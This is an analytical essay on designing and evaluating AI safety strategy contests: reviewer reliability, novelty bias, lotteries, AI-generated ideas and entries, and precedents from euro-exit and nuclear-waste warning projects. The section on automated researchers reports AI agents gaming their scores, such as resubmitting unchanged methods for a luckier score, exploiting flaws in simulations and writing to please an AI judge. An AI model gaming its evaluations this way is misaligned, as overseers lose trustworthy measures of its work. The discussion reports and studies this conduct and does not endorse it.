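The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging about single scores. It used 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, and the average of the three to five reviews an application typically received had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for "good" reliability, the funders would have needed eight to about 15 reviewers per application.

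Gebauer planned to normalise judges' scores to correct for judges who are generally harsh or generous. This would probably help very little. In the Norwegian data, removing all such differences reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%, because most of it arose from how particular reviewers read particular applications. Choosing specialists didn't help either, since they disagreed somewhat more than other reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria, examples of what each score means, and more time for each review to help more, but only modestly.

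Discussion can make judges look more reliable than they are. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a set of slides on an earlier experiment by the same team as the NIH study, reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no more than chance. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them, because each panel had reached its own consensus. Judges of a strategy contest could still learn from talking to one another, as Gebauer hoped, but they should record their scores first.

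Safety strategies are probably harder to judge than medical grant proposals, because two judges may disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive in two years or 20. Medical reviewers broadly agree on what a successful project looks like.

### Do judges mark down new ideas?

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested this in a field experiment very similar to a strategy contest. An American medical school invited ideas for research on hormone-related disease and offered $2,500 to each of the 12 best entrants. It received 150 entries, averaging about six pages. The researchers randomly assigned 15 entries to each of 142 evaluators, who gave 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. Evaluators didn't know who had written an entry or who else was scoring it.

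To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each entry with standard medical keywords, and the researchers counted how many pairs of these had never appeared together in a published paper. After adjusting for the topic, the author's record and how the entry was written, they estimated that the most novel entry would score 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Scores dropped mainly among the most novel fifth of entries, while a little extra novelty raised the scores of more conventional ones.

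The estimate uses only the 689 scores for entries from inside the university, and it depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the gap was only 0.25 points and could easily have been zero. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that very novel ideas may really be worse on average. In an earlier version, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) thought doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of the penalty. The study is good evidence that judges can be biased against novelty, but not that they will take nearly three points off every highly novel plan.

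Evaluators were also harsher on work close to their own, and this finding is clearer because they were assigned at random. The closest evaluators scored work about one point lower than the most distant ones. A contest organiser who sends plans for inspecting data centres to inspection experts, and plans for treaties to generalists, may therefore put the inspection plans at a disadvantage. Giving every entry one specialist and one outsider would be fairer.

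Some funders try to support unusual ideas with a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. In one Swiss call, 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one vote above the funding line, so reviewers would have had many chances to use one. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) tested the idea on 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected. One rule chose papers with a single unusually enthusiastic reviewer, and another chose those with the highest average scores. When each rule could select a number of papers equal to 10% of those accepted that year, the papers with the highest averages later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than those with a lone enthusiast, which did about as well as papers picked by lottery.

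Citations are a poor measure of a strategy's value and may undervalue unconventional work. Wang also had to infer judges' enthusiasm from their scores, whereas a judge with only one ticket might use it more carefully. Still, an organiser with money for one more prize should probably give it to the runner-up unless there is a specific reason to trust the dissenting judge.

### What judging errors cost

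The earlier calculation of the expected best of n entries, E(n), assumed that judges recognise the best one. If their scores have a correlation of r with true quality, and both follow a bell curve, the expected quality of the entry they choose is

r × E(n).

If judges' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the quality of the entries, the winner among 100 entries will on average be about 1.25 standard deviations better than the mean entry (0.5 × 2.51). A perfect judge choosing from only ten entries would do better, averaging 1.54. The imperfect judges would need about 570 entries to match that.

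Adding judges raises r. If a single score has reliability ρ and each entry gets k independent scores, the correlation between their average and the verdict of an unlimited number of similar judges is

r = √[kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)].

A reliability of 0.25, within the Norwegian range, gives a correlation of 0.5 for one judge. The table also includes the cost of reading, based on the figures in Gebauer's smallest budget: half an hour per review at $50 an hour.

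| Judges per entry | Correlation r | Winner of 100 entries, in standard deviations above average | Cost of reading 100 | Winner of 600 entries | Cost of reading 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 | $2,500 | 1.55 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 1.77 | $7,500 | 2.19 | $45,000 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 2.05 | $15,000 | 2.52 | $90,000 |
| 9 | 0.87 | 2.17 | $22,500 | 2.68 | $135,000 |

Gebauer planned for 100 entries and three reviewers, which comes to $7,500, and allowed up to $10,000. For 600 entries, about as many as Patel received, the same plan would cost $45,000, more than twice Patel's prize money. Reviewing them would take 900 hours, or nearly four working weeks for each of six judges. The plan's rate of $50 an hour is also probably well below what senior experts normally earn.

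An organiser could spend $15,000 on having one judge read each of 600 entries or six judges read each of 100 entries. The smaller contest would produce the better winner (2.05 versus 1.55). An organiser with a fixed budget should therefore find out how many judges are available before advertising widely.

The correlation between judges' scores and whether a plan would work is lower than the table implies, and nobody can measure it. Adding judges cancels out individual quirks but not shared errors. If every judge wrongly believes that governments will never act, even 100 judges will mark down a good plan for a treaty.

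### Screening, blinding and lotteries

Screening is the obvious way to reduce the cost of judging. One judge could skim all 600 entries for ten minutes each, at a cost of $5,000, and pass the best 60 to three judges for another $4,500. The total of $9,500 is about a fifth of the cost of a full review. But if the skimmer's impression has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, a generous assumption for a ten-minute skim, the best entry has a 38% chance of being among the 540 rejected. Keeping 180 entries lowers that chance to about 12% and raises the total to $18,500, still less than half the cost of a full review. Reviewers agree more about weak work than about strong work, so a screener should reject clearly hopeless entries and leave close comparisons to the panel.

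Blind review, in which judges don't know who the authors are, protects unknown writers from judges who favour famous names. Open Philanthropy used it in the first of its three rounds of judging, and Gebauer planned to hide the judges' names from entrants too. Blind review would not remove a bias against novelty, since the evaluators in the medical school's contest showed that bias even though they were blind. It also hides information that matters if the prize is partly for hiring. In a small field, judges may recognise an author from the argument alone. They may also have seen the author's name already if the organiser accepts recently published work, as Gebauer planned to.

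Gebauer offered anonymous entry to reassure senior researchers, but if even the organiser doesn't know who the entrants are, nobody can check them for conflicts of interest, pay them or invite them to develop the plan. One administrator could hold the names and keep them from the judges and the public. Gebauer also proposed keeping the losing entries private, which spares the entrants embarrassment but prevents outsiders from finding a good idea that the judges missed.

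Some funders discard weak proposals and then draw lots among the rest. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists several, including the European Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy. Chance already plays a large part in ordinary review. Wang cites an Australian study of 620 funded grants, which found that 59% would sometimes have gone unfunded if different reviewers had scored them.

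The British Academy introduced its lottery partly to reduce the load on assessors. Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial* reports that applications then rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round, and that about 60% passed the quality threshold. Assessors no longer have to rank the applications that pass, but they have almost twice as many applications to check, so it is unclear whether their total work fell. In the 2025–26 round, the British Academy made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications.

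A lottery suits a funder making hundreds of small grants better than an organiser looking for one plan. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* points out that a lottery can choose a proposal over a clearly better one if both pass the threshold. In a strategy contest, a lottery fits best in the first round. If the judges can't separate the outlines ranked 8th to 15th, they could draw lots for the last three paid places instead of debating them further.

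Holding the draw before anyone reads the entries saves the most work. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach et al., 2025) studied a German funding programme that did this and also found an association with lower estimated costs. An early draw can also produce a better winner. In a contest with 600 entries and $15,000 for reading, if the organiser discards 400 entries unread and three judges read each of the other 200, the expected winner is 1.94 standard deviations above average, against 1.55 if one judge reads each of the 600. But people who had spent weeks on a plan would be justifiably angry to learn that nobody had read it, so the draw is more acceptable when entries are only a page long.

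### Was the contest worth running?

Even perfect judging of the entries wouldn't show whether the exercise itself worked. Organisers of AI safety contests have mostly reported how many people entered and who won, and only sometimes what they themselves learned.

| Contest | Entries | What the organisers learned | People hired as a result | Use of the entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK, 2022 | 197 | Several new ideas, but most approaches were familiar | Not known | No sign that later work depended on one |
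| Worldbuilding, 2022 | 144 teams | Not known | Not known | A podcast about eight of the worlds |
| Open Philanthropy's worldview contest, 2023 | 135 | Judges' views changed little as a group | Not known | Not known |
| Patel's blog prize, 2026 | More than 600 | Not known | Not known, though hiring was the aim | Not known |
| Swift Centre, 2026 | 29 | Not known | Not known | Not known whether any minister acted |

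Entries are easy to count, but their number mostly reflects publicity and how little work the call demanded. Each entry also costs $75 for three reviews.

Counting ideas that were new to the hosts is more informative, though hosts who have read little will find many ideas new. The Alignment Research Center's claim to have learned something is more credible than most because the center had published its list of counterexamples before the contest. Hosts of a strategy contest could similarly write down in advance the ten plans and ten objections they expect to receive.

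If the aim is to find people, an organiser can count the entrants who later get jobs in the field. On his Manifund page, Gebauer credits the ELK contest with finding James Lucassen and Oam Patel, and Open Philanthropy's contest with finding Quintin Pope. He doesn't say what the three would have done otherwise, and someone able to win such a contest might well have found a job without it.

Whether anyone adopts a winning plan is a more direct measure of the exercise's value, but it can take years to find out. Even if an official does adopt the plan, it may be because it matched what the department already wanted to do.

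Counterfactual value, meaning what the contest produced that would not have appeared without it, takes all this into account. Estimating it also requires subtracting what people would otherwise have done with their time. If 100 entrants each spend 40 hours, they use 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work, while reviewing every entry three times takes only 150 hours. Vanessa Kosoy has said that she might not have written her research agenda without the AI Alignment Prize, which is the kind of evidence an organiser needs. An organiser could easily ask all entrants whether they would have done their work without the contest, once the results are out and they no longer have a reason to flatter the organiser.

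### A comparison group

People's guesses about what they would have done without the contest or prize are unreliable, so an organiser would ideally compare entrants with a similar group who had no contest or no prize. Nobody seems to have done this for an AI safety contest.

The easiest comparison is between winners and losers. Wang's study was possible only because the conference publishes the scores of rejected papers. Most studies of grants follow only the funded projects, so they can't show whether reviewers rejected anything better. A contest organiser could keep every entry and score, with the entrants' permission, and check a year later which ideas people had taken up. If people had taken up the losing ideas as often as the winning ones, the judging would have added little.

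Winners may do better afterwards because the prize helped them or because their work was better to begin with. A lottery can separate the two explanations. Casadevall and Fang (2016) point out in *Reply to "Funding by Lottery"* that it creates an opportunity to study what funding does for researchers. Suppose 20 outlines in a strategy contest have almost the same score, and the organiser draws lots to give ten of the entrants $5,000 each to continue. Any large difference between the two groups after six months would probably be due to the money.

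This would still not show whether the call caused people to write plans they would not have written anyway. To find that out, an organiser could list 60 people able to write a strategy, invite 30 of them at random to a closed contest, and search for plans by all 60 four months later. If 12 of the invited people and four of the others had written one, the invitation would have produced about eight extra plans. If the contest cost $100,000, each extra plan would have cost about $12,500. Dividing by all 12 plans would understate this as about $8,300.

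One practical problem is that the uninvited people might hear about the contest and hold back their work in the hope of another contest. With groups this small, a result of 12 plans against eight could also easily be due to chance. Finally, the organiser would have to leave out 30 capable people, which is hard to justify if time is short. The organiser could partly address this by inviting the second group as soon as the first had finished, perhaps to criticise the first group's plans.

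## Asking AI systems for strategies, and receiving entries they wrote

An AI system is a much cheaper comparison group than 30 uninvited experts. Before publishing a call for entries, an organiser can ask a large language model the question a few hundred times and read the answers. The organiser could have had any plan in those answers without the contest, so an entrant who submits the same plan adds little.

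Patel chose the questions for his *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* partly because models did badly on them. He complained that models give five plausible answers but lack the "context and taste" to pick out the crucial factor and work out what follows from it.

### Patel's questions put to a model

Ethan Fast, one of Patel's readers, checked this by putting the four questions to GPT-5.4 repeatedly, giving the answers Elo ratings (the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses) and grouping similar answers. He concluded that the model found the right considerations but missed the view of the problem that settles which one matters most.

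The winning essays illustrate the difference. Pannu built her whole answer to the question about the OpenAI Foundation around ending the airborne spread of disease, rather than listing pandemics, safety research and lobbying with sensible remarks on each. Erdil built his essay around the claim that ordinary good policy would be enough, so readers who thought he was wrong knew which claim they disputed.

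Fast's test was informal and covered one model. Repeated sampling also mostly shows a model's default answers, but a person could supply the frame in the prompt and have the model fill in the details.

### Ideas that look good on paper

Researchers have made more careful comparisons using ideas for experiments. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 experts on language models $300 each for an idea, with $1,000 bonuses for the best five. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics, and 79 experts reviewed both sets without knowing which ideas were the AI's. They rated the AI's ideas higher for novelty (5.64 out of ten against 4.84) and slightly lower for feasibility, though the feasibility difference could easily be due to chance.

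The comparison was a little unfair to the people. Most of them thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas, whereas the AI system wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic and put forward only those it ranked highest. Asking a model for more ideas is nearly free, but the answers soon repeat, and only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct. This repetition reduces the benefit of writing more ideas, because the best of 200 independent ideas should be only about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 3.6 for the best of 4,000.

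In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Other experts then scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | People's ideas, on paper | AI's ideas, on paper | People's ideas, carried out | AI's ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
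| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the people's on every measure beforehand, but lower on all of them afterwards. If each idea counts once, the final differences could be due to chance, but it is unlikely to be chance that the AI's scores fell much more than the people's. Reviewers judging the ideas on paper had overrated the effectiveness of the AI's ideas by 1.9 points and had barely overrated the people's.

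This is a problem for judges of a strategy contest, who see only the "on paper" half of the table. A panel would have chosen the AI's ideas and never found out that they disappointed. Models have improved a great deal since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their ability to write a convincing proposal has presumably improved too.

The closest research evidence for Fast's point about framing comes from a more recent paper, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026). The researchers took 11,683 published scientific papers and identified the four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier studies and asked for a new idea. Then they classified every human and AI idea by the kind of gap it claimed to fill and the kind of work it proposed.

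Only 12% of the human papers started from the need to connect separate pieces of work, compared with 47–64% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5% of the human papers and 23–39% of the AI ideas. The experiment probably exaggerates this difference. The models saw a handful of papers and had to look for gaps across them, which encourages ideas that combine those papers. The human authors could also draw on their own data and failed experiments.

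Individually, the AI-written ideas were not obviously worse than the human ones. An automated grader scored how precisely each idea identified a bottleneck, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas averaged 2.60 out of 3, compared with 2.56 for those in the human papers. So a judge who reads one AI-written plan may see nothing wrong with it, and would notice how similar the plans are only after reading 50.

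A tendency to combine things could be useful for safety strategies, since somebody has to combine the modules that separate teams write. An organiser could give this job to a model and have the teams check the result.

### Automated researchers against 28 people

By 2026, AI systems could test their own ideas as well as propose them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. This problem had been the first topic listed for OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants.

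In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) extended the approach to ten known failures of AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score, shared the result with the other four, and tried again.

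The score on each benchmark was

closed = (s − b) / (1 − b),

where b is the model's result before training and s its result afterwards. For example, a model that tells the truth 40% of the time before training and 85% afterwards has closed 75% of the gap to perfection. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. A method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions did not count.

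For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and Chen and colleagues carried them out. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, published a summary with a chart that makes the agents' lead over human researchers look larger than it is. The chart shows the agents closing 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%, but the agents' figure averages their results after more than 150 attempts in a run, while the humans' figure averages the first attempts of six people. According to the same summary, the agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal, which must therefore have closed roughly 60–70% of the gap.

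Anthropic does not treat the result as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, though some of those ideas may have needed only a small correction. The agents' figure is also the highest of about 150 noisy measurements. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a random error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high.

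The costs also suggest that repetition was the agents' main advantage. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the hardware that trained the small models. One person working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200 and produced one untested idea. The agents could test about 150 of their own ideas for roughly the same price.

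Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas and 30 without them, and both groups did about equally well. This counts slightly against Hobbhahn's idea of stockpiling project proposals for AI systems, because the AI systems did not need the human ideas, at least on problems like these.

The first version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that people already know how to measure.

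### A strategy has no score

The agents could improve their methods because they learned within about an hour whether each one had worked. A joint pause can't be improved this way because nobody can try it 150 times and keep the best version.

A narrow range of ideas matters less when an AI agent has a reliable score, because it can start from an unoriginal idea and improve it until it is good. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods belonged to one family, and across the ten failures their scores kept rising even though their ideas did not become more varied. A strategist without such a score depends much more on having considered the right idea in the first place.

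An organiser could ask another AI system to score the strategies, but then the first system would learn to write whatever the second one scores highly. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, the best AI judge agreed with the experts' ranking of ideas only 53.3% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The experts agreed with one another 56.1% of the time. Newer models may be better judges, but this would be hard to check for strategies because nobody has a set of plans whose results are known.

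*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even if no AI is sabotaging the work, automated research can look compelling and contain a critical error that neither people nor AI systems notice. People would then be confident that they had solved a problem they had not. The paper is about alignment research, where some tasks are hard to supervise, but almost every step of a safety strategy is hard to supervise. For example, a model might write that rival companies will accept inspectors because it is in their interest, and the claim would sound just as plausible if it were false.

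AI systems are more promising for modules that someone can score, such as a method of detecting hidden training runs. Agents could try thousands of methods in a simulated data centre, though they would probably also look for flaws in the simulation. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

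### Entries that an AI wrote

Contest organisers can receive AI-written plans without asking for them. After Patel published the winning essays, several readers alleged that an AI had written one of the three. One had run it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-generated, and said the result more or less confirmed the suspicion, but acknowledged that such programs sometimes flag human writing. The allegation remains unconfirmed. Patel's rules welcomed the use of language models for research but did not mention writing, so it is unclear whether an AI-written essay would have broken them.

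Some of the same readers also objected to the argument and complained that two of the essay's four proposals were the same. If they were right, such flaws are a better reason to mark an essay down than AI authorship, and judges can check for them without an AI-text detector.

Manifund's rules were more explicit. Austin allowed entrants to use AI but required them to disclose it, and accepted at most two entries per person or team. He later removed about half the entries from the public list for falling below a quality bar. He said he did this in response to poor AI-written entries, though the bar was not strictly about AI use.

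One of the affected entrants, Camerlinck, had disclosed that Claude helped with the essay. He complained that the rules had never mentioned this standard, so honest entrants could not try to meet it. Organisers are entitled to hide weak entries, but Camerlinck has a point about the incentive, because future entrants will not disclose AI use if they suspect that judges will read their work less generously for it.

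Open Philanthropy banned AI-written essays in 2023. Such a ban is hard to enforce, because a person may have the idea and a model write the sentences. To compare human and AI ideas fairly, Si and colleagues had a model rewrite all of them in the same style. In a small test, experts then guessed which ideas came from people and were right half the time, no better than chance. A detector might correctly identify the rewritten texts as a model's prose, but that would not show whose ideas they contained.

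One reader had advised Patel to discard every entry that a detector scored above some threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Real rates vary with the detector and the text. If an AI wrote 120 of 600 entries, the detector would flag 108 of them, along with about ten that people wrote. If an AI wrote only 12, the detector would flag about 11 of those and about 12 that people wrote, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. A flag is therefore enough reason to talk to an entrant but not to reject their entry.

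Limits on the number of entries are easier to enforce and may matter more. An agent that costs $4 an hour can write a plan for a few dollars, and the organiser pays $75 to have three people review it. Noisy judging also rewards anyone who submits many copies. If each entry gets one score with a reliability of 0.25, and an entrant submits ten reworded copies of an average plan, each scored by a different judge, the highest-scoring copy will on average score about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. A single plan that is truly better than 98% of the others will on average score only 1.0 above it. With three judges for every entry, the highest-scoring copy drops to about 0.8 and the better plan usually wins.

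Patel allowed each person one entry, which prevents anyone from submitting many unless they enter under several names. Interviews would catch some of the people who do. An organiser with ten finalists could talk to each for half an hour and ask what they would change if transformative AI came three years later than their plan assumes. Someone who used a model heavily but understands the plan could answer, and it would not matter much whether they or the model had written the sentences.

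### Do contests still have a purpose?

If a model can produce hundreds of plans for the price of a single review, offering $20,000 for plans may be hard to justify. This objection is already strong for problems with a reliable score. For example, a funder who wants a better way to train deception out of a small model should probably pay for agents and computing before paying for a prize. The objection is weaker for strategies, because models' ideas have been narrower than people's and nobody can quickly tell which are good. This may change, so organisers should test it again with each new generation of models.

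A common defence of contests is that they find people, as Patel hoped his would, but AI-written entries weaken this defence. An organiser who only wants ideas loses nothing if a model wrote the best entry, but one who wants to hire may choose someone whose main contribution was the prompt. Patel reduced this risk somewhat by not promising the job to the winner.

Contests also secure readers for the answers, because an organiser who announces judges and a prize has promised that somebody will read the entries. Nobody has to read a plan that a model writes in a private chat. A winning plan also has an author who can defend it to an official, correct it when circumstances change and perhaps help to carry it out. A flood of low-effort entries would damage the promise of a reader first, because it depends on judges having time to read.

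An organiser could use the models' strengths to protect that time. Before the contest opens, it could do what Fast did, then publish the 20 best answers with the call and pay only for entries that improve on them or show why they would fail. People who had only put the question to the same model would then have little to submit.

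## Contests and open calls in other high-stakes fields

No company or government seems to have carried out a winning plan from an AI safety contest, so there is little direct evidence that such plans are useful. Other fields have a longer record. Organisers have asked outsiders how to leave a shared currency, how to warn distant descendants about buried waste, how to deal with an oil spill and how to test millions of people for a new virus. Some of the answers about the oil spill and virus testing were in use within months.

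### A plan for leaving the euro

In October 2011, during the Greek debt crisis, Lord Wolfson, who ran the clothing chain Next, offered £250,000 for the best plan for countries to leave the euro. According to Residua's *The Wolfson Economic Prize* (2011), written on the day of the launch, he realised that the governments affected could not openly discuss such a plan. Savers who heard that Greek officials were preparing to leave would have had good reason to empty their accounts. A retailer could ask for a plan with less risk of causing a panic.

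Wolfson's question was conditional. Entrants had to assume that some member states would leave the euro zone, and explain how to manage the process to give all current members the "soundest foundation" for future growth. Wolfson, quoted in the Levy Institute's *40 Million Pennies for Your Thoughts*, also wanted them to describe the euro zone that would remain, balance the interests of workers, savers and debtors, and consider the effect on banks around the world.

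Entrants had 15 weeks. City A.M.'s *Bootle's team wins £250,000 for Grexit plan* reports 422 submissions, including one from an 11-year-old boy in the Netherlands. The judges chose five finalists, who were guaranteed £10,000 each, and in July 2012 gave the main prize to a team from the consultancy Capital Economics.

In *Leaving the euro*, Bootle (2012) planned for one weak country to leave while the others stay, and called it Greece for simplicity. He paid little attention to the case in which all the members agree to dissolve the currency, because he thought it "just about the least likely" way for the euro to break up. He argued that telling a country that wants to leave to get everyone else's consent first doesn't help it. An AI plan that begins with an agreement between the United States and China has the same weakness.

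| When | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a month before | Prime minister, finance minister, central bank governor and a few officials | Plan the departure in secret, and speed it up if the news leaks |
| Friday | Government | Tells its euro-zone partners and international bodies, then the public, and closes the banks and markets |
| Weekend | Government | Converts its debt into the new currency, starts renegotiating it, adopts an inflation target and orders new notes and coins |
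| Monday | Government | Converts all domestic wages, prices, loans and deposits at one drachma to the euro |
| Monday or soon after | Banks and markets | Reopen, and the drachma falls |
| Three to six months later | Government | Has enough new notes and coins to end the euro's status as legal tender |

The team's summary, Capital Economics' *Wolfson Economics Prize 2012* (2012), estimates that the new currency would fall by 30–50%, adding about 10% to consumer prices over two years. The government would probably default on enough of its debt to bring the total down to 60% of national income. Bootle also argued that the European Central Bank should lend freely to banks and accept its share of the losses on Greek debt, and that the richer northern countries should cooperate with the leaver because that would be in their own interest.

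The plan is specific partly because Bootle could draw on many precedents, including decades of devaluations and the breakup of earlier currency unions. He also looked into details such as how long it takes to print banknotes. He thought the established view "happens to be broadly right" and saw no need for a clever new solution. He described the result to City A.M. as "detailed and thorough, but not novel". Like the imaginary plan to send federal inspectors into an AI company, it would have lost to a more original entry if the judges had given novelty enough weight.

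Most of the criticism concerned secrecy. A reviewer on VoxEU, a website for economists, argued that Greece would leave the euro in order to devalue, so anyone with money in a Greek bank would gain by moving it abroad first. Europe's integrated markets would let them move enormous sums, and leaving would take long enough for them to do it. The reviewer thought secrecy on the necessary scale was impossible, because "Europe is no North Korea". The finalists disagreed among themselves about secrecy. City A.M.'s *Wolfson Prize* reports that Jens Nordvig of the bank Nomura expected open discussion to calm the markets.

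Remy Davison, who graded the finalists in The Conversation's *Escaping the Eurozone*, pointed out that people had already withdrawn at least €75 billion from Greek banks. He gave Bootle a C– and Nordvig and his colleague a B–, his highest mark, and thought none of the plans could work quickly without great disruption. In *Graham Bishop's comment on the Wolfson Economics Prize*, Bishop objected to the question. He wrote that people who study a departure normally conclude that it is so difficult that countries should put their effort into keeping everyone in. A prompt that takes the departure as given excludes that answer, just as Hobbhahn's prompt excluded a long pause.

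A public contest was also poorly suited to obtaining a plan that depends on surprise, because any saver could read in advance that the banks would close on a Friday evening. An organiser who wants a plan for catching AI companies that hide training runs would face the same problem, and could address it by asking entrants for a public summary and a confidential annex.

It is unclear whether any government used Bootle's plan. In 2012 he believed that at least a partial break-up was inevitable, according to Fortune's *It's time to break up the euro* (2012), but no country has left, so the plan is untested. When a Greek departure began to look more likely again, his firm said in Capital Economics' *How would Greece leave the euro?* that most of the plan still applied. This is a fair example of how a conditional plan can be useful even when its condition isn't met, because the firm already had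 a detailed draft, and updating it must have been much quicker than starting again.

The Institute of Economic Affairs, a London think tank, held a similar contest, offering €100,000 for the best blueprint for Britain's withdrawal from the European Union. Its shortlist included a 15-year-old. It is not clear whether officials drew on any of the blueprints. But Britain left in 2020, so a historian could compare them with what the government did, which is impossible for Bootle's plan.

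### Warnings that have to last 10,000 years

In the early 1980s the Human Interference Task Force, an American group of experts, considered how to stop people from accidentally digging up buried nuclear waste during the next 10,000 years. Languages change beyond recognition over such a period, and civilisations may collapse. In 1982 Roland Posner, a linguist in Berlin, put the problem to scholars of semiotics, the study of signs, and also recruited three of the task force's advisers. The journal *Zeitschrift für Semiotik* published their answers in 1984 and has since reissued them as *Und in alle Ewigkeit … Kommunikation über 10000 Jahre* (2025).

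In response, Thomas Sebeok, who had worked with the task force, proposed an "atomic priesthood" that would pass on the warning through rituals and legends. Fabbri and Bastide (1984), in *Living detectors and complementary signs*, proposed a siren powered by the radiation itself and a "ray cat" that would serve as a living radiation detector, with proverbs and myths to explain what it meant. They doubted that people would understand their warning signs, and thought society should let the exact locations of the waste be forgotten.

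Posner's exercise produced proposals but no decision about which to build. The American government needed a decision because it wanted to open the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store in New Mexico for waste from its weapons programme. Sandia National Laboratories' *Risk Considerations for WIPP Passive Institutional Controls* (2015) explains that experts believed a serious amount of radiation could credibly escape only if people broke into the store. Sandia, a government laboratory, therefore split the problem in two and gave each half to different people.

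*Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) relied on expert judgment because no experiment, observation or model could settle how people might accidentally break into the nuclear waste site. Four teams of four, which included physical, social and political scientists, first described the societies that might exist near the site over the next 10,000 years. One team's report, *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude?* (Benford, Kirkwood and colleagues), used a six-step process to work out how accidental break-ins might happen and opened each chapter with a short fictional scene.

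Sandia then asked a second panel, divided into two teams, to design the warnings. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Excerpts from Expert Judgement on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion*, the panel members also had to estimate how well their design would work against different kinds of intrusion. The first team included an anthropologist, an archaeologist and an astronomer who searched for extraterrestrial intelligence.

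The order matters because a warning that works in one future may fail in another. *A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments* lists the judgments that the experts had to supply, namely what future societies would be like, whether the markers would survive, and whether they would deter anyone. One simple way to combine these is

intrusions = Σ pᵢ × dᵢ × (1 − s × hᵢ),

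where pᵢ is the probability of society i, dᵢ is how often it would drill into an unmarked site, s is the chance that the markers survive, and hᵢ is the chance that its people understand and obey them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the markers have an 80% chance of surviving. There is a 60% chance that the future society is cautious, in which case it would drill into the site once in 1,000 years without markers and would obey surviving markers 90% of the time. There is a 40% chance that it is careless, in which case it would drill five times without markers and would obey surviving ones half the time. The expected number of intrusions in 1,000 years is 2.6 without markers and about 1.4 with them, a reduction of 47%. A designer who considered only the cautious society, because it is more likely, would expect a reduction of 72% and overlook the society that causes about 88% of the remaining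 intrusions.

Trauth's *Expert judgment on markers to deter inadvertent human intrusion* lists seven principles that the second panel agreed on. The first is that the site must be marked, the opposite of what Fabbri and Bastide had recommended. The messages should be truthful and informative. The marker system should have several components, levels of detail and means of communication, such as words, pictures and scientific diagrams. The builders should use materials that aren't worth recycling, presumably so that nobody carries them off. Countries should also work together to preserve knowledge of where their waste is.

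The Department of Energy, which was responsible for the site, wanted to claim that its markers and records would make intrusion 99% less likely for the first 700 years after closure. The Environmental Protection Agency had expected the department to elicit this key figure from experts. The department had not done so, although the government had already asked two panels of experts about the future, so the agency rejected the claim in 1998. The store was allowed to open without credit for the markers and records.

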